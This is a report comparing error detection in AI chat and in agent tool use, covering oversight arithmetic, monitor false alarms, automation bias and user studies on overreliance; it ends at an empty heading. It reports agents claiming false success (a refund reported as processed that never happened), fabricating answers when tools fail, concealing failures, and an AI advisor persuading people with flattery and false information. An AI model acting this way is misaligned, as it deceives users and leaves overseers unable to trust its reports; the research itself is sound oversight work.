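# Detecting and monitoring errors when AI agents use tools, compared with conversation

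## How an error comes to light in a conversation and in an agent run

People use large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, in conversations and in agent runs. In a conversation, the model replies to a person, who reads the reply before acting on it. In an agent run, a person sets a goal and the model works towards it through other software, searching databases, editing files, sending messages or moving money, often for many steps before it reports back. Models make mistakes in both settings, but once a model calls tools, its mistakes "no longer stay on the page", as Kraishan puts it in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026). An agent's wrong action may already have changed a file or an account by the time anyone reads about it.

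Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. The study defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. More precisely, an agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool call is one request by the model to software outside it, such as running a command, editing a file or querying a database. The trace of a run is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls, inputs and results. Oversight is what people do to notice, stop or correct an AI system's errors. With agents, much of the oversight falls to the user, who is also trying to get work done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) examines this double role.

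A visible failure produces an outward sign, such as a crash, an error message or a failed test, while a silent error produces none. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in an experiment where a coding agent sometimes delivered a defect that broke the automatic checks and sometimes one that passed them. A silent error is not necessarily small. In *TinyMonOS* (2026), a case study of an operating system that an AI agent wrote, a faulty multiplication produced wrong positions in lists of data. Nobody noticed, because the code used the same wrong position for writing and for reading, and the two mistakes cancelled out. Such a defect shows only where the data reaches code from elsewhere, or where someone compares it with a value computed separately.

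Tools can also fail silently. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) sets three conditions for a silent failure: the call appears to succeed, the returned information is incomplete or otherwise unfit for the task, and the user or agent who relies on it gets no adequate warning. One example is a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) describes a real service that filters records by job seniority and company size. The service found 28,417 matches when the size was written as "51,200" and 160,884 when it was written as "51-200", the same number as with no size filter. Both responses carried the normal success code, and an agent could not tell from the response that the service had ignored the size filter.

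### One exchange and one run

In a chat, a person can notice an error at three points: when reading the reply, when checking it against a second source, and after acting on it, when the result doesn't match what the reply said. While reading, the person can judge the reply only by its text and what they already know. The whole answer is on the screen, and nothing outside the chat changes until the person acts. A reader who doesn't know the subject can easily miss an error, because a model can present invented content as fluently as fact.

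An agent runs in a loop, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The run starts from a goal, and the software combines the person's request with standing instructions, a list of tools and the current permissions. At this point a person can catch an error only in their own wording, such as a request to "delete the old files" that doesn't define "old". The model may then write a plan, and anyone who reads it can spot a wrong approach before the agent changes anything.

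The model then calls a tool by naming it and supplying the inputs. The surrounding software runs the request, in some setups only after an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow that one action. This is the last point at which a person can prevent an error in that action instead of repairing it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to software, recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that applications show the inputs beforehand, but it leaves the interface to whoever builds the application.

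The result of a tool call goes back to the model. Under the protocol, a field in the result marks a failed call, and the standard recommends passing such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. A person sees the result only if the application displays it and the person is watching. The model then either makes another call or ends the turn. Each result stays in the model's context, so one misreading can affect the rest of the run, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in a single turn. At the end of the turn, the model writes a report and control returns to the person. For a coding agent, the main product is often the changed code on the machine, so someone who reads only the report is checking a description of the work.

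The loop lets an agent catch errors using tool results, which a model without tools doesn't have. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, quotes Anthropic's advice that agents should take "ground truth" from tool results at each step. A coding agent can run a broken function, read the crash message and repair the code with no person involved. *TinyMonOS* records 113 defects in the operating system itself, 40 of which showed up at build time, mostly because the compiler rejected the code. Many of an agent's errors therefore come to light during the run, but they do so in text that the model reads, and a person may never learn of them.

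### The same refund in both settings

The chat example is a real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked in the reply, did not allow requests after travel. Moffatt bought a flight that day and a return flight five days later, then applied for the refund on 17 November. On 8 February 2023, after he had sent a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words". The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02, including interest and fees.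 Air Canada gave no information about the nature of the chatbot, so it may not have been a language model, but that makes little difference to how the error surfaced.

Now suppose the customer asks an agent with access to the payment system. The agent calls the refund tool and the payment service rejects the call, but the agent writes that it has made the refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a similar case in which an airline agent reported a "refund of $686 processed to your card" but the database held no record of one. Advani calls it false success when an agent reports that a task is done but the files, records or accounts show that it is not.

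The customer has only the report to go on, and the normal delay in card refunds helps to hide the error. *Refund and cancel payments*, a guide for merchants from the payment company Stripe, says a refund takes about 5 to 10 business days to appear as a credit to the customer. For up to two weeks, the customer can't tell a missing refund from a slow one. The merchant could find out at once, but only if a person or program checks for a record of the refund. A real refund appears in Stripe's dashboard and triggers an automatic notice to the merchant's software, while a rejected call produces no such record.

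| Setting | Who could notice | Evidence | When | What has changed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Customer | Linked page contradicts the reply | Before booking | Nothing |
| Chat | Airline staff | Refund application, later the screenshot | From six days after the chat; admission after about three months | Customer has bought tickets at full fare |
| Agent | The agent itself | Error in the tool result | Right after the call | Nothing; an honest report is still possible |
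| Agent | Merchant's staff | No refund in the payment records | Same day, if they look | Customer believes the money is coming |
| Agent | Customer | No credit on the card statement | After 5 to 10 business days | Merchant may have closed the case; customer may have spent against the money |

Moffatt could have found the contradicting evidence from the start but did not, so the chat setting made it possible to catch the error but did not ensure that he would. The agent's customer had no opportunity to catch the error until the credit failed to arrive.

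A tool call can succeed even if the action it starts later fails. Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses* explains that "Refunded" means Stripe has initiated the refund, but does not guarantee that the money has reached the customer. If a bank cannot process the refund, it returns the money, which can take up to 30 days, and Stripe then notifies the merchant. If an agent had reported this refund as made, its report would have matched every record available that day. A state check, which examines the records directly instead of relying on the agent's report, would also have missed the failure unless someone repeated it weeks later.

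### Ways an error can surface

Six routes cover most cases, and a person is not always the first to have the evidence.

- The person reads the error. This is the main safeguard in a chat, and it works when the reader knows better or bothers to check. With agents, people may look only at the outcome. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed did not go through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working".
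- The person sees the consequence, such as a refused fare, a missing credit or a program that breaks. This can come late, but it needs no vigilance beforehand.
- The tool returns an error. Kraishan planted faults in 24 multi-step tasks and ran six models on them. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error message and in 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had planted nothing, so the second figure flatters them somewhat.
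- The agent admits the failure. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, put four agents through 2,100 runs with faulty tools. When the system denied permission outright, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure and 15.3% in a wrong answer stated as fact. When the tool returned truncated data, the share of wrong answers stated as fact rose to 38.3%. If payment tools behave alike, a plainly rejected refund call would usually lead to an honest report, and the refund example is the minority case. None of the four agents ran on the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better, but truncated data was the worst fault for every one of them.
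- An automated monitor, software that checks results or reads the trace, flags the error. Somebody still has to act on the flag. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents went on to report the suspect figure in 77.4% of the runs that a model judge (a language model that assesses the agent's work) had flagged, and in 64.4% of the runs where the agent received a warning.
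- A later audit finds it. Of the 113 product defects in *TinyMonOS*, 54 appear in no commit message, the note that accompanies each saved change to the code. They turned up only in the full transcript. The agent had repaired them, but someone who read its notes alone would never have known that they existed.

### Between chat and agent

Few products are purely conversational or purely agentic. Many chat assistants search the web or look up a customer's records before they answer, and the customer-service agents in Advani's study change bookings during a conversation. Bolin notes that an agent may also end its turn with a question, and Anthropic found that on complex tasks its coding agent, Claude Code, paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

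For oversight, whether a system is called an agent or a chat assistant matters less than how many actions it takes, whether people can inspect them, and whether they can be undone. These features can vary separately. A coding agent may edit a hundred files in a way that lets people review and reverse every change, while a chat assistant with access to email can, in one step, send a message that nobody can recall.

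An agent can take many actions before a person next checks its work. Across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found an average of around 10 actions per human prompt, and sometimes over 100. In a chat without tools, the model takes no actions between checks, because the person reads each reply before the next one.

It also matters whether anyone can undo the actions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A model judged each call on its own, and the estimate doesn't account for how long an error stays hidden. For example, Stripe lets merchants cancel some card refunds, but only for a short period, so a refund to the wrong customer may be easy to cancel in the first hour but impossible to cancel by the time someone notices that the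 accounts don't balance.

Finally, the person may see the result itself or only a report of it. In the telephone-support tasks in Advani's data, the simulated customer could check the outcome independently, and false success made up 3% of failures, compared with nearly half in the airline and retail tasks. Advani thinks independent checking may explain the gap, but wants more settings of this kind before calling it the cause.

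## Theory: why errors are harder to catch when steps go unwatched

The more steps an agent takes between human checks, the more chances it has to make an error, and the further an error can spread before anyone looks. Simple arithmetic, using illustrative rather than measured probabilities, gives a sense of how large these effects could be.

### The arithmetic of errors and delay

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, whatever happened at the other steps. The chance that a 50-step run contains no error is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so roughly four runs in ten contain at least one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps an agent can take for a given chance of finishing without errors. If p is the accuracy per step, the agent can take about ln(s)/ln(p) steps before that chance drops to s. The chance drops to one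 half after about 69 steps when p = 0.99, and after about 693 when p = 0.999.

Now suppose a person reviews the work after every k steps and notices an existing error with probability d at each review. If the error is equally likely to fall on any of the k steps, an average of (k − 1)/2 further steps pass before the next review. The person may then miss it. On average it takes 1/d reviews to notice an error, so 1/d − 1 of them fail, and each failed review lets another k steps go by. The average delay, in steps, is therefore:

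(k − 1)/2 + k(1/d − 1)

In a chat, k is 1, and a person who has an even chance of noticing the error each time they check notices it one reply later on average. If the same person checks an agent's work every 40 steps, the average delay is about 60 steps.

| Steps between reviews (k) | Delay if d = 0.9 | Delay if d = 0.5 | Delay if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 14.5 | 94.5 |
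| 40 | 23.9 | 59.5 | 379.5 |

How carefully someone checks can matter more than how often. Someone who skims every chat reply and notices one error in ten takes more steps on average to find an error than someone who carefully reviews every tenth step.

The formula assumes that the chance of noticing the error stays the same from one review to the next, that each review covers all the work so far, and that nothing else reveals or repairs the error. If the person looks only at the newest steps, an error missed in one review may never be reviewed again. The formula also counts steps rather than time. An agent may take 60 steps in a few minutes, but each one can change something.

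### Rare errors and false alarms

Software can read every step, which brings k back to 1, but when errors are rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose one of 200 actions is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. On average it raises 0.9 real alarms and 199 × 0.05 = 9.95 false ones, so only about 1 in 12 alarms is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about 0.45% of the harmless actions.

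*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on coding agents that ran 2025 models. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the opening part of a run and judged whether the run was already past saving. It caught 18.2% of such cases when it knew only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the task's main requirements. It wrongly flagged 2–3% of early stretches from successful runs. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but half of the 600 runs in the test had failed. If only one run in 200 were failing, a monitor that caught 28.8% of failing runs and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the others would raise about 17 false alarms for every correct one.

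### How real runs depart from the arithmetic

In real runs, one error can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy still fell over successive turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not have this weakness. GPT-5, another reasoning model, completed 2,176 steps in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which under the simple formula means about one error in 10,000 steps. Most real tasks have more ways to go wrong than adding numbers, but a good agent can clearly do much better than 0.99 accuracy on easy steps.

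Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a run. Much of the debate uses data from METR, which tests AI models, on how agents' success rates vary with the time a task takes a person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the risk per minute of human working time is roughly constant, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. He changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the risk per minute fell as tasks went on for every model.

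Such data cannot settle the question because tasks differ in difficulty, as Ruiqi Zhao shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per step and the other half 1%. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 20 steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining runs is about 2.2%, even though the risk has not changed within any task. Zhao therefore gave two reasoning models the same problems at two lengths. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the same first steps when the task was longer, in large part because the longer version came with longer lists to read.

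Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that a curve that assumes constant risk fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The models were mostly small or old, so the results are weak evidence about current agents, but they show that a curve can fit well even when its assumption is wrong.

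Agents also repair many of their own errors, which the formula for error-free runs does not account for. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of successful runs included at least one error that the agent recovered from. *LH-Bench* (2026) records 590 errors by three coding agents, which corrected 70.3% of them. If an agent repaired 70% of its errors in the 50-step example, the share of runs with a lasting error would fall from 39% to about 14%.

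However, the errors that remain are harder to notice. In *LH-Bench*, the agents recovered from more than 85% of errors that came with clear, compiler-style messages, but from only 17% of those with ambiguous configuration signals. If the two kinds were equally common at first, the ambiguous ones would make up about 85% of what was left. Self-repair therefore leaves a person fewer errors to find, but the person may be less likely to notice each one that remains.

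*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failed runs by six models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on long office-style tasks across several applications. Mistakes in perception, planning or deciding when to stop stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step. The researchers then restored each agent to a point at or after its error and let it continue. GPT 5.5 recovered in 21.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7%. Delay made recovery less likely for every model, and none recovered when 25 steps had passed. By then, the screenshot that showed the error had dropped out of the agent's memory, which held only the latest 20. The test leaves out errors that agents repair easily, because all these runs had already failed once, and GPT 5.5 contributed only 69 cases.

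Telling the agents where an error had occurred helped more than telling them only that there was one. This matters for human oversight because a person who notices a bad result at the end of a run may not know where the error occurred.

Errors also tend to come early. Across 1,184 failed coding runs, Zhao and colleagues found the decisive error at a median of step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. A person who reviewed such a run only at the end would find the error about 20 steps late, rather than the 13 steps the formula gives for k = 27. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong place, and no error message appeared until step 23.

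The median window between the decisive error and the point after which the agent never recovered was one step, though in 44% of failed runs it was three steps or more. A review every 40 steps would usually miss that window, but a late reviewer can still undo the work and start again, which the agents did not do.

### Errors that persist in chats

Errors can go uncorrected even when the user reads every reply. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65%. The models guessed at missing details, answered too soon and then relied on their early answers even when new information contradicted them.

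Newer tests show the same tendency. All five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) did worse when a request arrived in pieces, though how much worse depended on the task. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), whose tests included GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5, reports relative drops of up to about 30% when users changed what they wanted during a chat.

The cause is in dispute. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models infer, not to a lack of ability. If this is right, the user is well placed to correct the error, because only the user knows what the request meant, but the user has to notice the misreading first. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an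 assistant that records the opposite. Every flight the assistant then offers is wrong. The traveller can reject them all, but the rejections don't reveal which earlier answer the assistant misunderstood.

Coding chats have a similar problem. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested older models over eight turns. In 40–73% of tasks, behaviour that had worked earlier was lost, and later turns rarely restored it. A person who reads only the newest code may see nothing wrong. In the delay formula, k stays at 1 for chats, but d can be low.

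### Attention and skill

The arithmetic treats d as fixed, but research on automation suggests that d falls when people watch a reliable system. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask that operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. The operator's skills fade from lack of practice, but the operator has to take over when something unusual has happened and the job needs more skill than normal.

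Bainbridge, citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Psychologists call the decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement. Experimenters have now measured a fall in attention over a session among people supervising agents. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approval prompts carry the same risk, since a person can click "allow" without taking in the command.

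Operators also need to know what the system has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who returns to an agent after 40 steps has had no such preparation. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can follow, the person can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge warns that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, and concludes that "automatic systems should fail obviously", a principle that silent errors in agent runs violate.

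Two related ideas explain why people check too little even when they could check more. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does without enough checking, and complacency is a lapse in monitoring a system that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) explained both through attention, after researchers had mostly treated them separately. It found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. People often start an agent so that they can do something else, whereas a person in a chat usually has to read the reply to continue.

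The analogy with industrial plants and aircraft has limits. A user can often pause an agent, read its trace and reverse its changes, which a pilot cannot do with an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge advised shutting a system down automatically when this is simple and cheap. The vigilance findings therefore apply most directly to people who watch an agent live, and less to those who review a finished set of changes.

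### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend these ideas to agents. Reliable oversight needs critical judgement, knowledge of the task and an understanding of what the agent is doing. They argue that long use of automation weakens all three, so "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve work too easily, developers treat the approvals as evidence of success, and training then favours agents whose plans are confident and easy to skim. Some parts of this argument have much stronger support than others.

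| Link in the argument | Evidence cited | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| People stop paying attention to approval prompts | Reports from companies and users | Agents |
| Overseers trust an agent's plan, or code that passes its tests | Study of experienced developers | Agents |
| Agents sometimes conceal failures | Tests of agents under constraints | Agents |
| AI use weakens critical thinking | Studies of people using AI, for example to write essays | Mostly chat AI |
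| Monitors lose skill and awareness | Plants and flight decks | Analogy |
| Acceptance rates shift with fatigue | Repeated alerts in clinical software | Analogy |
| Easy approvals train agents to seek more of them | Research on flattery by chat models | Hypothesis |

The evidence from agents shows that people take shortcuts when overseeing them, but not that overseeing agents makes the same people worse at it over months or years. That central claim rests mainly on evidence from older automation and on studies of people who used AI to do a task rather than supervise an agent.

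Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

- **Strategic friction** makes people think before they approve, for instance by recording their own view before they see the agent's.
- **Decision design** reserves human attention for the choices that need it, and lets people review related changes as a batch.
- **Behavioural monitoring** looks for signs of fading attention, such as shorter reviews with no change in the approval rate.
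- **Training** includes regular practice at the task without AI.
- **Workload and scheduling** covers breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- **Role design** gives oversight to people who have the expertise and do not gain from approving the work.

Some of these involve trade-offs that the delay formula can quantify. Batch review increases k, the number of steps between reviews, in the hope of increasing d, the chance that a review catches an error. For a person who notices 10% of errors when approving every step, switching to batches of ten shortens the average delay only if they then notice at least 69% of errors per review.

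Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. This would measure d directly, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

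They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The point about permission is convincing, but the point about speed is a prediction. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt its coding agent more often than new ones do, which is a sign of some adaptation.

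The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. According to slides hosted by NASA, more automation brings larger benefits when it works and larger problems when it fails, and transparency can reduce those problems while keeping the benefits. Mitchell and colleagues agree in part, but point out that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom read them closely, and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session.

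The third is that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, and that training on human preferences would pass on the weaknesses of tired raters. They would accept such training if developers audited approvals against independent measures of oversight quality. State checks could provide part of that audit by showing which approved actions had gone wrong.

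## Experiments on people checking conversational answers

A person can ask a chatbot to explain or reconsider its reply, or check it elsewhere, before acting on it. How long an error lasts in a chat therefore depends mainly on d, the chance that the person notices it.

To estimate something close to d, researchers give people questions with known answers, show them chatbot replies, some deliberately wrong, and count how often people's final answers match the wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer this way is called overreliance. The measure is rough because people can reject a wrong answer by luck. On a question with two options, a person who ignored the chatbot and tossed a coin would reject half of the wrong answers.

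### How often people accept wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 US adults eight general-knowledge questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A chatbot answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants could open the sources, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

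Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, put eight hard medical questions to 192 people in the US, nearly all with degrees and none in medical jobs. Again, half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and this time people could follow links and search Google. One group saw plain answers. The other three also saw a measure of the model's uncertainty: a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or coloured highlights on doubtful words.

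Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments. In the third, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then received advice on five of them. The researchers chose the fifth from those the student had answered correctly, and students' average confidence in these answers was 95%. The AI advisor then argued for the wrong option. Some students chatted with the advisor for up to five minutes, while others saw only a one-line hint.

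| Task | What people saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer only | 78% | 67% |
| General knowledge | Answer and explanation | 83% | 78% |
| General knowledge | Answer and sources | 68% | 73% |
| General knowledge | Answer, explanation and sources | 77% | 80% |
| Medical | No uncertainty shown | 52% | 83% |
| Medical | One score for the answer | 55% | 77% |
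| Medical | A score for each reasoning step | 52% | 82% |
| Medical | Doubtful words highlighted | 57% | 89% |
| Question already answered correctly | One-line hint | 17% | Not tested |
| Question already answered correctly | Conversation | 42% | Not tested |

The general-knowledge figures look worst partly because the researchers kept only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the planted error often matched what a participant would have guessed anyway. People judging the medical answers could tell right from wrong to some extent, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. In the third experiment, a short chat led 42% of the students to abandon the right answer, even though they had been sure of it and should have found the error easy to reject.

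None of these rates applies directly to everyday use. The tasks were short questions with settled answers, and in two of the three experiments half of the replies were wrong, far more than most users would see. Participants also knew they were there to evaluate. Jones's instructions told students to think critically because the advisor might be wrong, and the medical study had a search panel next to the answer. People who are trying to get something done may check less, especially if their chatbot is usually right. But people may take more care over their own symptoms than over a stranger's medical question.

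The models in these studies, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.5, are much less capable than those of late 2026. This matters less than it would in a test of the models themselves, because the researchers chose which answers would be wrong. But newer models may make different kinds of errors, and these experiments can't show how well people would spot them.

### Length, explanations and tone

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each was to be right. They overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate.

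In the general-knowledge experiment, adding an explanation made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Acceptance rose by about 5 percentage points for wrong answers and 11 for right ones. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation or sources, but only 28% when they saw an explanation. People can always ask again in a chat, but they have less reason to do so when the first reply looks complete.

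A chatbot's tone may also affect whether people accept its errors. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. About half of the participants got a neutral chatbot, and the rest got one that gave the same answers with emojis, praise for the question and an offer to explore further. The friendly version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. The evidence is moderate, because the result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance and tone had no clear effect on how many questions people got right.

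In Jones's third experiment, the odds of accepting the wrong answer were about four times as high after a conversation as after a bare hint. However, the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as it could and had allowed it to use false information. A chatbot that made an honest mistake would probably persuade fewer people. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. In the fourth experiment, participants went along with AI advisors 83% of the time and with human advisors 65% of the time.

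### Stated uncertainty

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether explanations mislead people less when their wording reflects the model's confidence. They rewrote the explanations to express low, medium or high confidence. They also had access to the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which chatbots don't normally display. When the wording matched this internal confidence, people were better at judging the models' accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

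How an AI expresses uncertainty seems to affect whether people accept its errors. In a 2024 experiment on medical questions, led by Kim and summarised by Villavicencio and colleagues, people were less likely to accept errors when answers began "I'm not sure, but...". Impersonal statements of uncertainty worked less well. According to Yazan and colleagues, participants in the same experiment who had AI help did worse overall than those without it, even though they were free to consult other sources.

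More detailed displays of uncertainty have not helped so far. In the 2026 medical experiment, people who saw no display of uncertainty got 65.7% of the questions right, and the other three groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%, with no statistically significant difference. Highlighting doubtful words raised agreement with the chatbot, across right and wrong answers, from 67.4% to 73.0%, although a warning should lower agreement, at least when the answer is wrong.

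People also checked less when they saw a score for each reasoning step. They opened links on about 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty information. They were also less confident in their own answers, by 0.29 points on a five-point scale (a standardised effect of 0.40, usually considered small to medium). The researchers suspect that people treated the scores as a form of checking and so saw less need to check elsewhere.

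The earlier result may have been more encouraging because its confidence scores were better. A display of uncertainty can only direct attention to errors if the model is less certain when it is wrong. Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to a probability read from inside the model, whereas two of the three displays in the medical study used the model's own statements of confidence. These are often too high, and the researchers deliberately left them uncorrected to reflect current practice.

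### Sources that few people open

Of the features Kim and colleagues varied, only sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers without reducing acceptance of right ones. Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points when there was no explanation and by 6 when there was one.

Most participants got this benefit without reading the sources. Of the 308, 189 never opened one, while 45 opened at least one on all four questions that offered them. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. Opening a source probably helped, but people chose whether to open one, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent about twice as long on the question. They still stuck with the chatbot's error 63% of the time, although the sources were relevant and mostly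 accurate.

Page design affects how often people click. In an experiment on chatbots that search the web, *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) reports an average of 0.85 clicks when people had to expand a list to see the sources, and 0.32 when they could preview a source by hovering over it. A preview may satisfy a reader who would otherwise have opened the page. Sources can also reassure people who don't check them. Some of Kim's participants said that just having links made an answer more credible, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), in its review of earlier experiments, notes that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. The Air Canada chatbot linked to the page that contradicted it, and this evidence suggests that Moffatt's failure to notice the discrepancy was not unusual.

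Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to track which pages people visited, instead of relying on what people said afterwards. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened came from links the chatbot supplied. Checking was largely a personal habit, as 82 people consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on checking.

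In the medical experiment, people who saw scores for each reasoning step searched the web more often when the answer was wrong (34% of wrong answers, compared with 16% of right ones), but they still did not look up most of the wrong answers.

Searching doesn't guarantee a correction either. In Yazan's experiment, people who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. For the chatbot's wrong answer, the researchers had chosen the most common misleading answer in search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm it. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate. Checking a second source reveals an error only if that source doesn't contain the same error, and people who don't know the subject may struggle to tell whether two sources are independent.

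### Contradictions and asking again

A contradiction lets a reader find an error without outside knowledge. Three of the 12 wrong explanations in the general-knowledge experiment contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

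These contradictions arose on their own in the model's answers to three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap. People still missed about seven in ten of the wrong answers, even though the conflicting statements were in the same short paragraph. In an agent's trace, two conflicting statements may be dozens of steps apart.

Asking a chatbot again can reveal a contradiction. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant spent three more rounds checking the individual facts and reached the right answer.

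This was not typical. The 16 people then repeated the questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources or a challenge to the answer. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three, they changed a wrong answer to a right one, and in two of those ChatGPT had simply answered correctly the second time. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The numbers are small, but the follow-up prompts seem to have raised confidence more often than they corrected answers.

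### Knowledge and feedback

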